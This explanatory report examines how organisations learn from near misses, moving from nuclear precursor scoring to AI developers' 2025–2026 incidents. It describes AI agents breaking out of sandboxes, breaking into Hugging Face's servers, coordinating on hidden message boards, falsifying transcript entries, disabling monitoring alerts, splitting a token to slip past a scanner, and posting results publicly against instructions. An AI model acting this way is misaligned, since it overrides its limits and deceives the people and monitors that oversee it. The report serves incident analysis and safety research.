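The NRC also scores faults that nothing put to the test. Suppose inspectors find that a generator was broken for a month in which the outside power never failed. If the chance of losing outside power in any month is 1 in 400, the broken generator raised the chance of core damage by

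1/400 × (1/200 − 1/10,000) = 0.000012, or about 1 in 80,000.

The chance of core damage after a power loss with both generators in service is 1/10,000 (1/50 × 1/50 × 1/4). The fault therefore counts as a precursor, although nobody at the plant would have noticed anything unusual that month. Counting such faults could be valuable, since airlines seem to learn mainly from near misses whose danger is obvious.

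Adding up the scores gives an estimate of risk even when there have been no accidents. If an industry has 40 precursors in ten years, each with a 1 in 200 chance of becoming an accident, the expected number of accidents is

40 × 1/200 = 0.2.

At this rate, the industry would have an accident about once in 50 years. The accident record alone would probably not reveal the danger, because the chance of no accident in the ten years is 0.995 to the power of 40, or about 82 percent. If the industry then reduces its precursors to 10 in the next decade, the expected number of accidents falls to 0.05. The accident count would probably be zero in both decades, but the scores would show the improvement.

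A few events contribute most of the risk. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors*, the NRC evaluated 63,005 events and conditions from 1969 to 2005, and only 262 passed the threshold. Three scored above 1 in 10, including the Three Mile Island accident and a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. If each of the 261 events other than Three Mile Island gets the lowest score in its published range, they add up to about 0.26 expected accidents, and the two that scored above 1 in 10 account for nearly four-fifths of that. Someone who counted all 63,005 events equally would have learned very little about the danger of a meltdown.

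Precursor scores can mislead too. A path missing from the model adds nothing to the score, so the scores omit Perrow's unforeseen combinations until part of one happens and an analyst recognizes it. The NRC has also used the scores to judge its own performance, with a goal of no more than one significant precursor a year, so its analysts calculate figures that others use to judge the agency.

A new technology lacks most of what the method requires. Nuclear engineers know the main ways a core can overheat, and they have records of how often pumps, valves and generators fail. Plants keep the same basic design for decades, so old failure rates still apply. AI developers replace their models every few months and have neither an agreed map of accident paths nor failure rates for their safeguards. Without the map, engineers can't tell which part of a path an event has completed, and without the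 rates they can only guess the chance that the remaining safeguards would have held.

They can still keep records that let someone calculate scores later. The NRC's first major precursor report, published in 1982, covered events from 1969 to 1979, so most of them had happened before the program existed. Its analysts could score those events only because someone had recorded which equipment failed and which still worked.

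## What AI developers did with small failures in 2025 and 2026

AI developers have begun to publish records of their own failures. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has published several that show what its staff noticed and when, and what the company decided.

### The sycophancy update of 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered people, fueled their anger, validated their doubts and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), some of the company's testers reported before the launch that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not identify sycophancy as the problem.

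The other evidence favored a launch. Automated tests of the model's behavior generally looked good. OpenAI had also run an A/B test, giving a small number of users the new version and comparing their reactions with other users'. Those with the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI gave these results more weight than the testers' impression. Willison (2025), commenting on the company's account, thought this was its biggest mistake.

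The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this fault because it measured success partly by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update had also added as a training signal. A model that had learned to please people would do well on the test because of the fault. The testers were the only check that relied neither on users' approval nor on someone having already written a test for the problem.

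OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. But no test in the launch process measured sycophancy, so the researchers' knowledge had not yet become part of a routine.

By Sunday, April 27, the company could see that the model was behaving badly. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. It then promised to add sycophancy tests to the launch process, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. Most importantly, it promised to block a launch over problems such as deception or a bad personality, even if the only evidence was a tester's impression and the A/B results looked good.

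That promise may be hard to keep. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, and it doesn't say how often testers felt uneasy about an update that turned out fine. If they felt uneasy about most updates, their doubts in April were weak evidence, and a company that acted on such doubts would rarely release anything. If they seldom felt uneasy, OpenAI ignored a good warning. A record of testers' doubts and what happened afterward would show which was true.

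The promise also covered only launches, while the most important failures of 2026 involved models that OpenAI was training or testing for its own use.

### A long-running model in limited use

OpenAI handled one of those failures much better. Its July 20, 2026 post, *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, describes an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. About two months earlier, OpenAI had announced that this model had disproved a mathematical conjecture. The company allowed limited internal use and monitored what the model did.

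The model took unwanted actions that OpenAI's earlier tests had not revealed. In one case, staff told it to post an experiment's results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The experiment came from a public benchmark whose instructions were to post results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, and the model did so despite restrictions meant to keep it off outside systems. OpenAI quickly withdrew the submission, but other participants had already seen it and six successive record-setting entries cite it, so OpenAI could not undo the harm, though it was slight.

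In another case, the model tried to obtain private solutions that other systems had submitted to the same problem. When a security control blocked the attempt, the model looked for a workaround. OpenAI notes that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable on its own, although nobody would have approved the result.

OpenAI paused access and used these failures to change both the model and how staff supervised it. It built incident-derived evaluations, which are tests based on failures observed in use. For example, if a model posted something publicly after being told to keep it internal, engineers can build a test with similarly conflicting instructions and run it before and after retraining the model. OpenAI reports that models that did better on these evaluations also behaved more safely in use.

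The company also looked for causes and found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long sessions, so it trained the model to remember them better. It added a monitor that follows an entire session and can pause it and alert the user. It also gave users better ways to see what the model had done.

Before restoring access, OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low in severity, but it gives no figures for either claim. The replays were also imperfect because the model did not always attempt the same action again.

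In one of the misses that OpenAI describes as low in severity, the model tried to stop every process it could on a machine, but the command timed out. The damage would have been confined to that machine, but this was a near miss because only the timeout prevented it. In another, the model explored other machines without a good reason, and tried and failed to enter some that belonged to other employees. A reviewer who considers what might have happened if the attempt had succeeded could reasonably rate this miss as more severe.

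The episode is still a good example of what Sitkin recommended. Nobody planned the individual failures, but OpenAI limited their scale, had people watching, and could stop the work. It then built what it had learned into tests and a monitor, so the lessons don't depend on the memories of the staff involved.

OpenAI wrote in the post that it had seen no serious circumvention of safeguards since it began restoring access several weeks earlier. The same day, its security staff were dealing with a much larger failure in another part of the company.

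### The warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

From July 11 to 13, 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. (An agent is a model that carries out tasks using tools such as a web browser.) The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability and relied on a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, to contain them. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

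An internal research model did most of this, and agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released, did a smaller part. OpenAI describes the research model as highly persistent. The model in the earlier episode was also highly persistent, but OpenAI doesn't identify the two as the same model.

OpenAI had several warnings. Its technical report of August 26 reconstructs what staff saw and decided. The table shows the number of days from each date to July 20, when the company found that its agents were linked to the break-in and began to contain them.

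| Date | Who knew what | Decision | Days until July 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI doesn't report one | 55 |
| June 27 | On-call staff traced a security alert to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using a message board | Let the run continue | 23 |
| July 5 | Responders to an outage found that agents had gained administrator control of an internal software service | Take the service offline and revoke the agents' access | 15 |
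| July 7 | OpenAI had rebuilt the service and fixed the weaknesses it had found | Resume the evaluations | 13 |
| July 17 | OpenAI had learned that Hugging Face had disclosed a break-in | Ask Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data | 3 |
| July 19 | Security staff received another alert | Investigate | 1 |

The figure of 55 days is approximate because OpenAI dates the team's observation only to late May. The observation came 46 days before the break-in began, and the June alert came 14 days before it began.

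OpenAI's summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), is more critical of the company than the technical report published the same day. In the summary, OpenAI writes that some early signals "should have" triggered an earlier response, whereas in the technical report it writes that they "could have".

### Why the warnings had so little effect

The June alert shows that detection was only part of the problem. Agents gained administrator control of the software service on June 26. A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI the next day, and staff correctly traced the activity to ExploitGym but advised that the run didn't need to stop.

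OpenAI doesn't explain this advice, but staff may have worried less about the alert once they traced it to a hacking test, where they would expect alarming activity. The activity was still unacceptable, because the agents were supposed to attack practice targets inside the test and the service was part of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

OpenAI acted only after the agents used the service so heavily that it stopped working late on July 4. The next day, staff opened a security incident, discovered the agents' administrator access and took the service offline. OpenAI had lost nothing at the time of the alert, but the outage deprived it of a working service, which fits Sitkin's view that a loss has to be large enough to get attention. The delay also fits the research on near misses, since for a week after the alert OpenAI had clear evidence of danger but no visible harm.

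OpenAI's response in July was much more than a workaround. By July 6, it had removed a set of shared credentials, blocked the weaknesses it knew about, rebuilt the service and notified JFrog, the software's developer. These measures addressed how the agents had gained access but did not change their tendency to look for it. The agents reached the internet again through another route just after midnight UTC on July 8.

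The people who led this response also lacked information that their colleagues had. According to OpenAI, they did not know about the message board or realize how significant the communication between agents was. The team in May had seen a message board, and the on-call staff had identified one on June 27, eight days before the new incident. A leader who knew both facts might have asked why agents that were supposed to work separately kept finding ways to work together, and whether repairing the service would stop them.

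Stopping the evaluation in June would probably have helped prevent the break-in only if staff had used the pause to study the agents' behavior as well as the software. OpenAI did stop evaluations in July, and the problem returned within about a day after they resumed.

A response in May might have accomplished more, because OpenAI was still training the research model in May and June. It was using reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. In one training task, an agent was supposed to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it gained access to the original, copied it and received the reward. This spurious success automatically reinforced the fault, much as safe landings had led NASA's managers to accept more and more damage.

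OpenAI later found that during a training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly probed their surroundings without authorization. More serious forms of unauthorized communication also rose sharply. The company is cautious about how far this explains the break-in. But if it is right that the rewards contributed, ignoring the early failures made the problem worse, because each rewarded failure made similar ones more likely.

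Tasks that agents could not complete properly were also a cause of both the early and later events. On May 8, an agent given a task that depended on files it couldn't reach tried to break out of its sandbox and failed. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 (22 percent) that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those tasks accounted for 93 percent of the ones that agents discussed on the July message board. Even without foreseeing anything about Hugging Face, someone who had investigated the May event thoroughly could have asked which other tests contained impossible tasks.

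### What the outside investigators added

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study risks from AI, to examine the agents' behavior. Their three investigators spent a total of six days at the company. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

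According to the investigation, after approval on July 7, researchers resumed testing with several experiments that used at least tens of thousands of agents, many of which ran for days. Two days before the approval, OpenAI had discovered that agents had taken control of an internal service. A trial with a few closely watched agents would have tested the repairs at much lower risk, as OpenAI's limited use of the long-running model had done.

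METR and Redwood, which investigated the attack, interpreted it somewhat differently from OpenAI. In its technical report, OpenAI describes agents trying to cheat by finding solutions online. METR and Redwood found that the agents had worked out within hours how to produce the answers. They concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, because the agents wrongly expected it to check how they had obtained the answers. OpenAI's summary is partly consistent with this conclusion, since it describes agents that continued the attack days after they had the correct answer.

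This difference affects what a company should learn. If agents were only trying to get answers, developers could reduce the danger by keeping answers out of reach. If agents were trying to deceive a checker, developers should also worry about other checks, including the records investigators use. METR and Redwood estimated that agents had falsified some entries in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts they reviewed. All the cases they found were small experiments, and OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its own monitors rely on.

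Chance may have limited the damage. Early on July 12, many of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. The investigators suspect that something outside the agents' control shut them down, but don't know what. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13. OpenAI did not know that its agents were responsible until a week later (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

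The outside report adds little about the missed warnings. OpenAI set the period under investigation, June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the transcripts came from July 7 or later. The report did not cover the earlier training incidents or OpenAI's own investigation. Several OpenAI researchers told the investigators that the models involved had tended to improvise message boards since at least May. But the interviews were conducted after the break-in, so they don't show how many of those researchers knew about the tendency in May.

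The public therefore depends almost entirely on OpenAI for the account of who knew what. METR and Redwood disclosed other limits of their work. They accepted no payment, but they used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. OpenAI could also redact non-public information. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze the transcripts, although agents running that model had taken part in the attack. They also knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, but they stood by their conclusions.

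### Lessons that stayed in one part of the company

The two episodes of 2026 overlapped. OpenAI had restored access to the long-running model several weeks before July 20, so it had probably built the monitor for that model before the July evaluations began. OpenAI was also monitoring many training runs and most internal use of coding agents by reading the models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write out as they work. None of these chain-of-thought monitors ran on the evaluations that led to the break-in.

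The difference in outcome may have had more to do with organization than with technical knowledge. In the first episode, the people who saw the failures were evaluating whether the model was safe to use, and the company could respond by withdrawing it. In the second, the signs went to a research team, then on-call staff, then people repairing a service, and each group could treat what it saw as a limited problem in its own area. The safeguards for customers were also not applied to the evaluations. After the break-in, OpenAI built an evaluation based on the incident and found that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT could make models more than 100 times less likely to attack its infrastructure.

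In August, OpenAI required chain-of-thought monitoring for training and evaluation whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol could use tools. It also began to define which events staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who may stop a run or approve a restart. For the most severe alerts, it expects responders to pause the activity unless they confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

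In June, staff investigated an alert, found a real cause and let the run continue. Under the new rule, that finding would be a reason to pause. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. But it improved those monitors using what it had learned from the incident, so they may do less well on a failure that looks different.

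### Were later responses faster?

A new incident tested these changes on September 20. An internal model in training gained limited internet access that its task did not allow and consulted an outside chatbot. According to Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026), the monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run stopped about two and a half hours after that.

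| Warning in 2026 | Time until OpenAI first stopped the activity | Time until wider containment |
|---|---|---|
| Team's observation in late May | About 40 days | About 55 days |
| Alert on June 27 | 8 days | 23 days |
| Alert on July 19 | About a day | About a day |
| Alert on September 20 | Under three hours | Pause in training followed |

The September response was clearly faster, but the final step still went wrong. OpenAI expected the run to stop automatically, but it did not, which confused the staff. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) calls this a kill switch failure. If the alert was of the most severe kind, two and a half hours was also about five times as long as the new rule allowed.

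Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the upgrades OpenAI made after the Hugging Face attack were insufficient to prevent another incident. The company paused training of its most capable models for 11 days. It had also paused some training after the July break-in, but this time the incident had done little visible harm. OpenAI treated it as a near miss, which it had not done in June.

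Public accounts of the second pause differ. TechSpot links it to the September 20 incident. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that it came hours after OpenAI disclosed a different set of incidents, in which agents had exceeded their instructions while searching federal websites over the summer. OpenAI said the agents had obtained no private information.

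Those summer incidents make the speed of the September response less reassuring. A company can respond within hours only to events it detects, and in late September OpenAI was still reviewing events from the summer. By October it had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A fair measure of response time would include these cases, some of which probably took much longer to find.

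OpenAI used the pause to deliberately look for failures. It had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and gave them code and hints. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it fixed before resuming training on October 1. These tests meet Sitkin's conditions better than any of the earlier incidents because OpenAI planned them, didn't know what they would find, and could correct the flaws before an agent exploited them in ordinary work.

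The monitors are also vulnerable. According to Vedomosti's *OpenAI начала обучать модели ИИ в офлайн-формате* (2026), OpenAI disclosed on October 21 that agents had weakened or disabled some internal monitoring alerts during coding tasks. The next day, METR and Redwood described several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

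The July break-in also helped make the September response faster, because it had brought new rules, more monitoring and pressure from lawmakers. The faster response is therefore poor evidence that OpenAI had become better at learning from small failures alone. Coal mines also became safer after deaths, but the improvement faded.

### Did one company's failure warn the others?

Soon after OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21, other AI companies wanted to know what had happened. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that OpenAI promised a technical report after its review but gave no date. Hugging Face published its own technical account on July 29, and OpenAI gave a presentation at a security conference on August 5. OpenAI's full report came out 36 days after its first disclosure.

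Some delay was reasonable, because early explanations are often wrong and a detailed account could help attackers. But other developers needed to know quickly that agents could cooperate through shared services, and OpenAI could have told them this without describing how. When OpenAI found the damage to its software service in early July, it reported the vulnerability to JFrog. It did not mention warning other AI developers in its account of those days, although members of the Frontier Model Forum had agreed in 2025 to share information about threats.

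OpenAI might have benefited from such warnings too. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that in the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta both disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during pre-release tests. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), Anthropic's incidents dated back to April. If Anthropic had recognized the first incident at the time and told its competitors, OpenAI would have had a warning months before July, much as the crew of TWA Flight 514 could have learned from United's near miss.

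The timing of these disclosures suggests but doesn't prove that OpenAI's failure led other companies to examine their own tests. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September it disclosed a fourth hacking incident, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). The disclosure date doesn't show whether the incident happened before or after these changes, so it can't show whether they worked. It is unclear what, if anything, Google changed because of its competitors' failures.

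The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results. METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically and independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones. The researchers would need broad access, including to training data and the models.

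Companies may become more reluctant to allow this as their legal risks grow. After the Hugging Face break-in, Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena, and 15 states told it to preserve documents. Outside lawyers took part in OpenAI's response, and the security experts it hired assisted those lawyers. Sitkin expected a large failure to make an organization defensive in this way, though OpenAI still published a long report and let outsiders interview its researchers.

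European law might not have required a report. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* explains that the EU's duty to report serious incidents applies once a company has put a model on the market. The research model that did most of the hacking was never for sale. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants the law to make companies publish what their engineers asked agents to do and what the agents did.

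## Whether practice on minor model failures prepares a team for serious ones

In 2026, OpenAI used one model's failures to develop new tests and a new monitor, while its staff missed warnings about another model. Whether such work prepares a team for serious failures depends on what the team retains from it and whether that still helps with more capable models.

Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy a project folder, and the agent deletes files the user wanted to keep. A backup happens to have copies, so this is a near miss. After dealing with it, the developer's team may have gained four things.

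| What the team gains | Example | It carries over if | It breaks if |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fix | Engineers train the model to ask before deleting files | The next model's failures have the same cause | The next model does the same damage another way, such as by overwriting the files |
| A test or monitor | A set of similar tasks, and an alert for mass deletions | The next model behaves the same way in tests as in use | The next model recognizes the test or gets around the monitor |
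| A practiced response | Staff know whom to call and who may stop the agent | The same people still have the authority and the means to stop it | The next model does its damage before they can act |
| A sense of how often things go wrong | 3 in 10,000 tasks end in an unwanted deletion | People give the next model similar work | The next model works for longer or has new tools |

### Fixes

The long-running model that OpenAI paused in 2026 got out of a sandbox that had held earlier models. According to OpenAI, the earlier models stopped and returned to the user when blocked, while the new one searched for an hour until it found a weakness. The sandbox had therefore held partly because earlier models didn't keep trying to get out. On another task, a scanner detected a login token and blocked the model, which then split the token into two disguised pieces and put them back together later.

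Agents can also get around a fix even when the model stays the same. After OpenAI rebuilt its internal software service on July 6, 2026, three early attempts by agents to reach the internet through it failed. According to OpenAI's technical report, an attempt first succeeded about 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online. Later that day the agents started a new message board, writing their messages in folder names rather than in files as they had before.

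A fix is more likely to last if it removes a cause that later models share. Training the long-running model to remember its instructions may be such a fix, because later models that work for days will probably need the same ability. OpenAI hasn't published results for those later models.

Some fixes change the harness, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools. In *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for coding agents, the choice of harness affected the safety of stronger models more than weaker ones. Weaker models often did harm in every harness, while a stronger model might do harm in one and not in another. A good harness may therefore become more valuable as models improve, but it doesn't protect another team that runs the same model in different software.

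### Tests and monitors

The best evidence on whether tests carry over to new models comes from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of predicting how a new model would misbehave. One used prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, much like an evaluation built from past incidents. The other, deployment simulation, took an ordinary sample of users' conversations with the previous model and had the new model write the next reply.

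The researchers then checked the predictions against what the released models did. For kinds of misbehavior whose rate changed by at least half, predictions based on the old failures got the direction of the change right 54 percent of the time, little better than chance, compared with 92 percent for deployment simulation. The comparison covers only nine kinds of disallowed content, such as sexual content, and a handful of releases. It also leaves out unauthorized actions by agents, which caused the serious incidents of 2026.

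A test built from old failures can make a newer model look safer than it is. In a hypothetical case, two models each give a bad answer to 1 prompt in 100, and their failures are unrelated. Engineers collect 1,000 prompts that the older model failed and try them on the newer one. The newer model fails about 10 of them, so it looks 100 times safer, although users will get as many bad answers as before. The test can still show that a particular failure has come back.

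Models can often distinguish a test from real use. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts, it labeled at least 98.9 percent of transcripts from traditional tests as tests, compared with about 5 percent of those from real use. A model that detects a test may behave better than it would in real use. Deployment simulation reduces this problem because it uses real conversations.

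OpenAI has reported success with its own incident-derived evaluations, but it changed the model, the monitoring and the user controls in the same period and had no comparison group. The reported success also concerns the model OpenAI was repairing, not a later, more capable one.

An agent may also be able to interfere with its monitors. OpenAI disclosed in October that agents had weakened some of its internal alerts, and afterward said it had no satisfying explanation yet, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026).

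### A practiced response

Of the four, the response is the most likely to carry over to serious failures, because knowing whom to call and who may stop a run doesn't depend on how a particular model works. A team that has practiced this on minor failures such as deleted files could use the same routine for a failure it has never seen, though nobody seems to have measured whether the practice carries over.

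The main threat to a practiced response is the speed at which agents act. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor surfaces a problem, according to its technical report. Responders to the most severe alerts then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, so a team could meet both targets and still let an agent run for an hour. On July 11, an agent uploaded a specially crafted dataset to Hugging Face at 04:35 UTC, and the company's server returned confidential configuration data at 04:38. No human team could have stopped that step after it began. The routine would have had to interrupt the agents earlier. OpenAI is also building a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers an alert.

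Teams can practice investigation as well as emergency response. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes looking for three groups of causes: how developers built and trained the system, the circumstances in which it was working, and errors in how the agent understood its task or acted on it. If a web page tricks an agent into sending a user's private data to a stranger, an investigator would look for both the malicious page and a missing filter in the system. Investigators need records to do this, including the agent's activity logs and details of its tools.

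Ezell and colleagues explain how to analyze an incident, but they don't test whether teams that use their method have fewer incidents. There appears to be no published study of incident drills at an AI developer, and no controlled comparison of teams that practiced on minor failures with teams that did not.

### A sense of how often things go wrong

Experience with one model can give a team a good idea of how often closely related models will misbehave. Williams and colleagues used deployment simulation to forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehavior in GPT-5.4. Overall, their forecasts were no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as in the previous model. This is encouraging for carry-over, because it means that many rates barely changed. But among the 11 kinds whose rate changed by at least half, deployment simulation gave a better forecast than the no-change assumption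 for 8.

The researchers made their largest prediction error on a minor failure they already knew about. GPT-5.1 had begun to use its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for the answer. They predicted that GPT-5.4 would do this in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times higher. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and real use, which engineers may be able to remove.

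Failure rates also change when people use a model differently. In the July evaluations, agents that reasoned for longer were more likely to use the improvised message board. A team that had only seen short runs would have underestimated the danger of long ones.

Simulations are unlikely to include very rare failures. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of 1 million has only about a 10 percent chance of including one. Williams and colleagues also warn that their results don't show the method would still work after a sudden change in what models can do.

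A team can't learn failure rates from published incident reports. In September 2026, OpenAI released accounts of six minor incidents and warned that the accounts did not show how often its models misbehave, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. A team that has read six vivid accounts may feel well informed without knowing whether each kind of failure happens once a day or once a year.

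### The case for learning from current models

OpenAI is the best-known advocate of iterative deployment, which means releasing models in stages and using what goes wrong to make the next ones safer. *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) explains that OpenAI once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) to arrive in a sudden jump, but now expects it to be one point in a series of gradually more useful systems. If each system resembles the one before it, lessons from one should mostly apply to the next.

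Experience can also correct a developer's expectations about which risks to prepare for. After about two years of giving outsiders access to its language models, OpenAI reported that people often misused them in ways other than those it had feared most. Staff who had prepared only for the dangers they imagined would have misdirected some of their effort.

OpenAI researchers make a similar argument for studying current models' awareness of being tested. They want to learn how it arises and how to reduce it before it matters more. Such work also trains people and produces reusable tools. Deployment simulation, for example, needs conversations with an earlier model, so a company that had never released one would have much less to work with. Williams and colleagues also adapted it to agents by having another model imitate the files and services an agent would use. They then showed a GPT-5.4 judge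 a real run and a simulated one and asked it to pick the real one. After they improved the simulation, the judge chose the simulated run 49.5 percent of the time, up from 11.6 percent and about the rate expected from guessing.

OpenAI doesn't claim that the lessons always carry over. It calls insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for future ones.

Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative thinks the approach works best when a company releases models often and changes little each time. He told Fortune that some of OpenAI's new systems could differ greatly from earlier ones (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*). A developer can respond by taking smaller steps, such as giving a new model to a few people, limiting how long the model works alone, and extending that limit only after reviewing what went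 wrong. This helps only if the model's abilities don't jump between steps, and competition gives companies a reason to take larger steps than they should.

### The case against

The most serious failures may not resemble minor ones. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, John Wentworth (2022) imagines someone asking an AI to design a cheap fusion generator for the home. The design works, but nobody thinks to ask whether it could be turned into a bomb. Testing the generator reveals no problem, so there is no small failure to learn from. His historical example is leaded gasoline, whose worst effects took decades to show. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that changes between models can make old precautions stop working or leave them aimed at the wrong threats.

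Serious failures can have smaller precursors, as the Hugging Face break-in of 2026 did weeks earlier. But a break-in that investigators can reconstruct is more likely than a hidden failure to have a visible history, so this case is weak evidence about dangers that leave no trace. A stronger argument for practicing on minor failures is that even a new kind of failure may require a familiar response. Staff who have practiced stopping a run can stop a misbehaving agent before they understand the cause.

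Fixing the visible part of a problem can also make the rest harder to see. Wentworth gives the example of a software executive who pays developers to reduce error messages. The developers remove the messages, the program fails silently, and the executive thinks it has improved. Wentworth believes that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its behavior, has the same effect because it rewards faults that people overlook.

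Ezell and colleagues cite a 2025 experimental study by Baker and others, which found that penalizing models for reasoning about cheating could lead them to hide the behavior. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* (2026), Mowshowitz accepts that iteration can work if developers use it to find the underlying problem, but he thinks those who patch one symptom after another are "sitting on a time bomb".

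Developers can partly protect themselves by keeping some tests and monitors out of training. If a model improves on the tests it trained on but not on the others, it has probably learned to pass those tests rather than to behave well. This protection weakens each time engineers use one of the other tests to choose between versions of a model, because they tend to keep versions that happen to pass it.

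Mowshowitz also thinks people have grown too used to misbehaving models. "We have become numb to all this," he wrote after OpenAI described the long-running model's failures, although he praised the company for taking the model offline. This numbness is the normalization of deviance that Vaughan described at NASA. Rules made in advance are a reasonable defense, since a rule that a certain alert stops the run applies to the fiftieth alert as well as the first, but managers can change them. OpenAI has been adjusting the long-running model's safeguards to interrupt users less often, which is sensible if most interruptions were false alarms but dangerous if staff had just grown tired of them.

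The last objection is that the first serious failure may leave nobody able to try again. Wentworth notes that if AI abilities jump suddenly, developers will have to get the design right on the first try for the first system that makes the jump. But practice can still help when the real task allows only one attempt. Bomb disposal technicians, who may not survive a mistake on a real bomb, train on dummies. Practice on minor model failures can help in the same way only if they resemble the serious ones.

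*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025), a response to Wentworth's essay, considers whether developers could start with an AI that accepts correction in familiar situations and carefully iterate until it always does. Even its author thinks that trying to build a superintelligence this way would be reckless and probably fail.

Other critics object that learning from released models puts the public at risk. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, called OpenAI's approach "reckless experimenting on the public", in Nolan's report. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, worries that the company will dismiss concerns as alarmist and keep releasing models until someone has overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, though he doesn't oppose releasing models in stages. Limited internal use reduces the risk to the public, but the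 July break-in began inside OpenAI and still harmed another company.

### How a developer could test preparedness

Airlines can't repeat a flight under identical conditions, but an AI developer can put the same model in the same situation a thousand times and measure directly whether a fix carries over. To test this, the developer would run the old and new models, each with and without the fix, first in the original situation and then in one where the model could do the same damage in another way.

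The results might look like these invented ones:

| Model and situation | Failures per 1,000 runs without the fix | With the fix | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, original situation | 40 | 2 | 95% |
| New model, original situation | 50 | 5 | 90% |
| New model, another route | 50 | 45 | 10% |

The last row shows that the fix mostly blocked one route, as OpenAI's repairs did in July, although the first two rows alone would suggest that it carried over well. The comparison takes few resources if the fix is in the harness. If the fix is part of training, the developer needs a second copy of the new model trained without it, so it might have to use a smaller model. The developer should also track the share of failures marked as fixed that reappear in later models during ordinary use.

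Testing how well people are prepared requires planted failures. Suppose a company has 12 teams that run agents and pairs those with similar work. In each pair, one team, chosen by coin toss, spends three months thoroughly investigating minor failures, while the other works as usual and gets the same practice later. Both teams have the same fixes and monitors, so any difference in how they handle the planted failures should come from practice.

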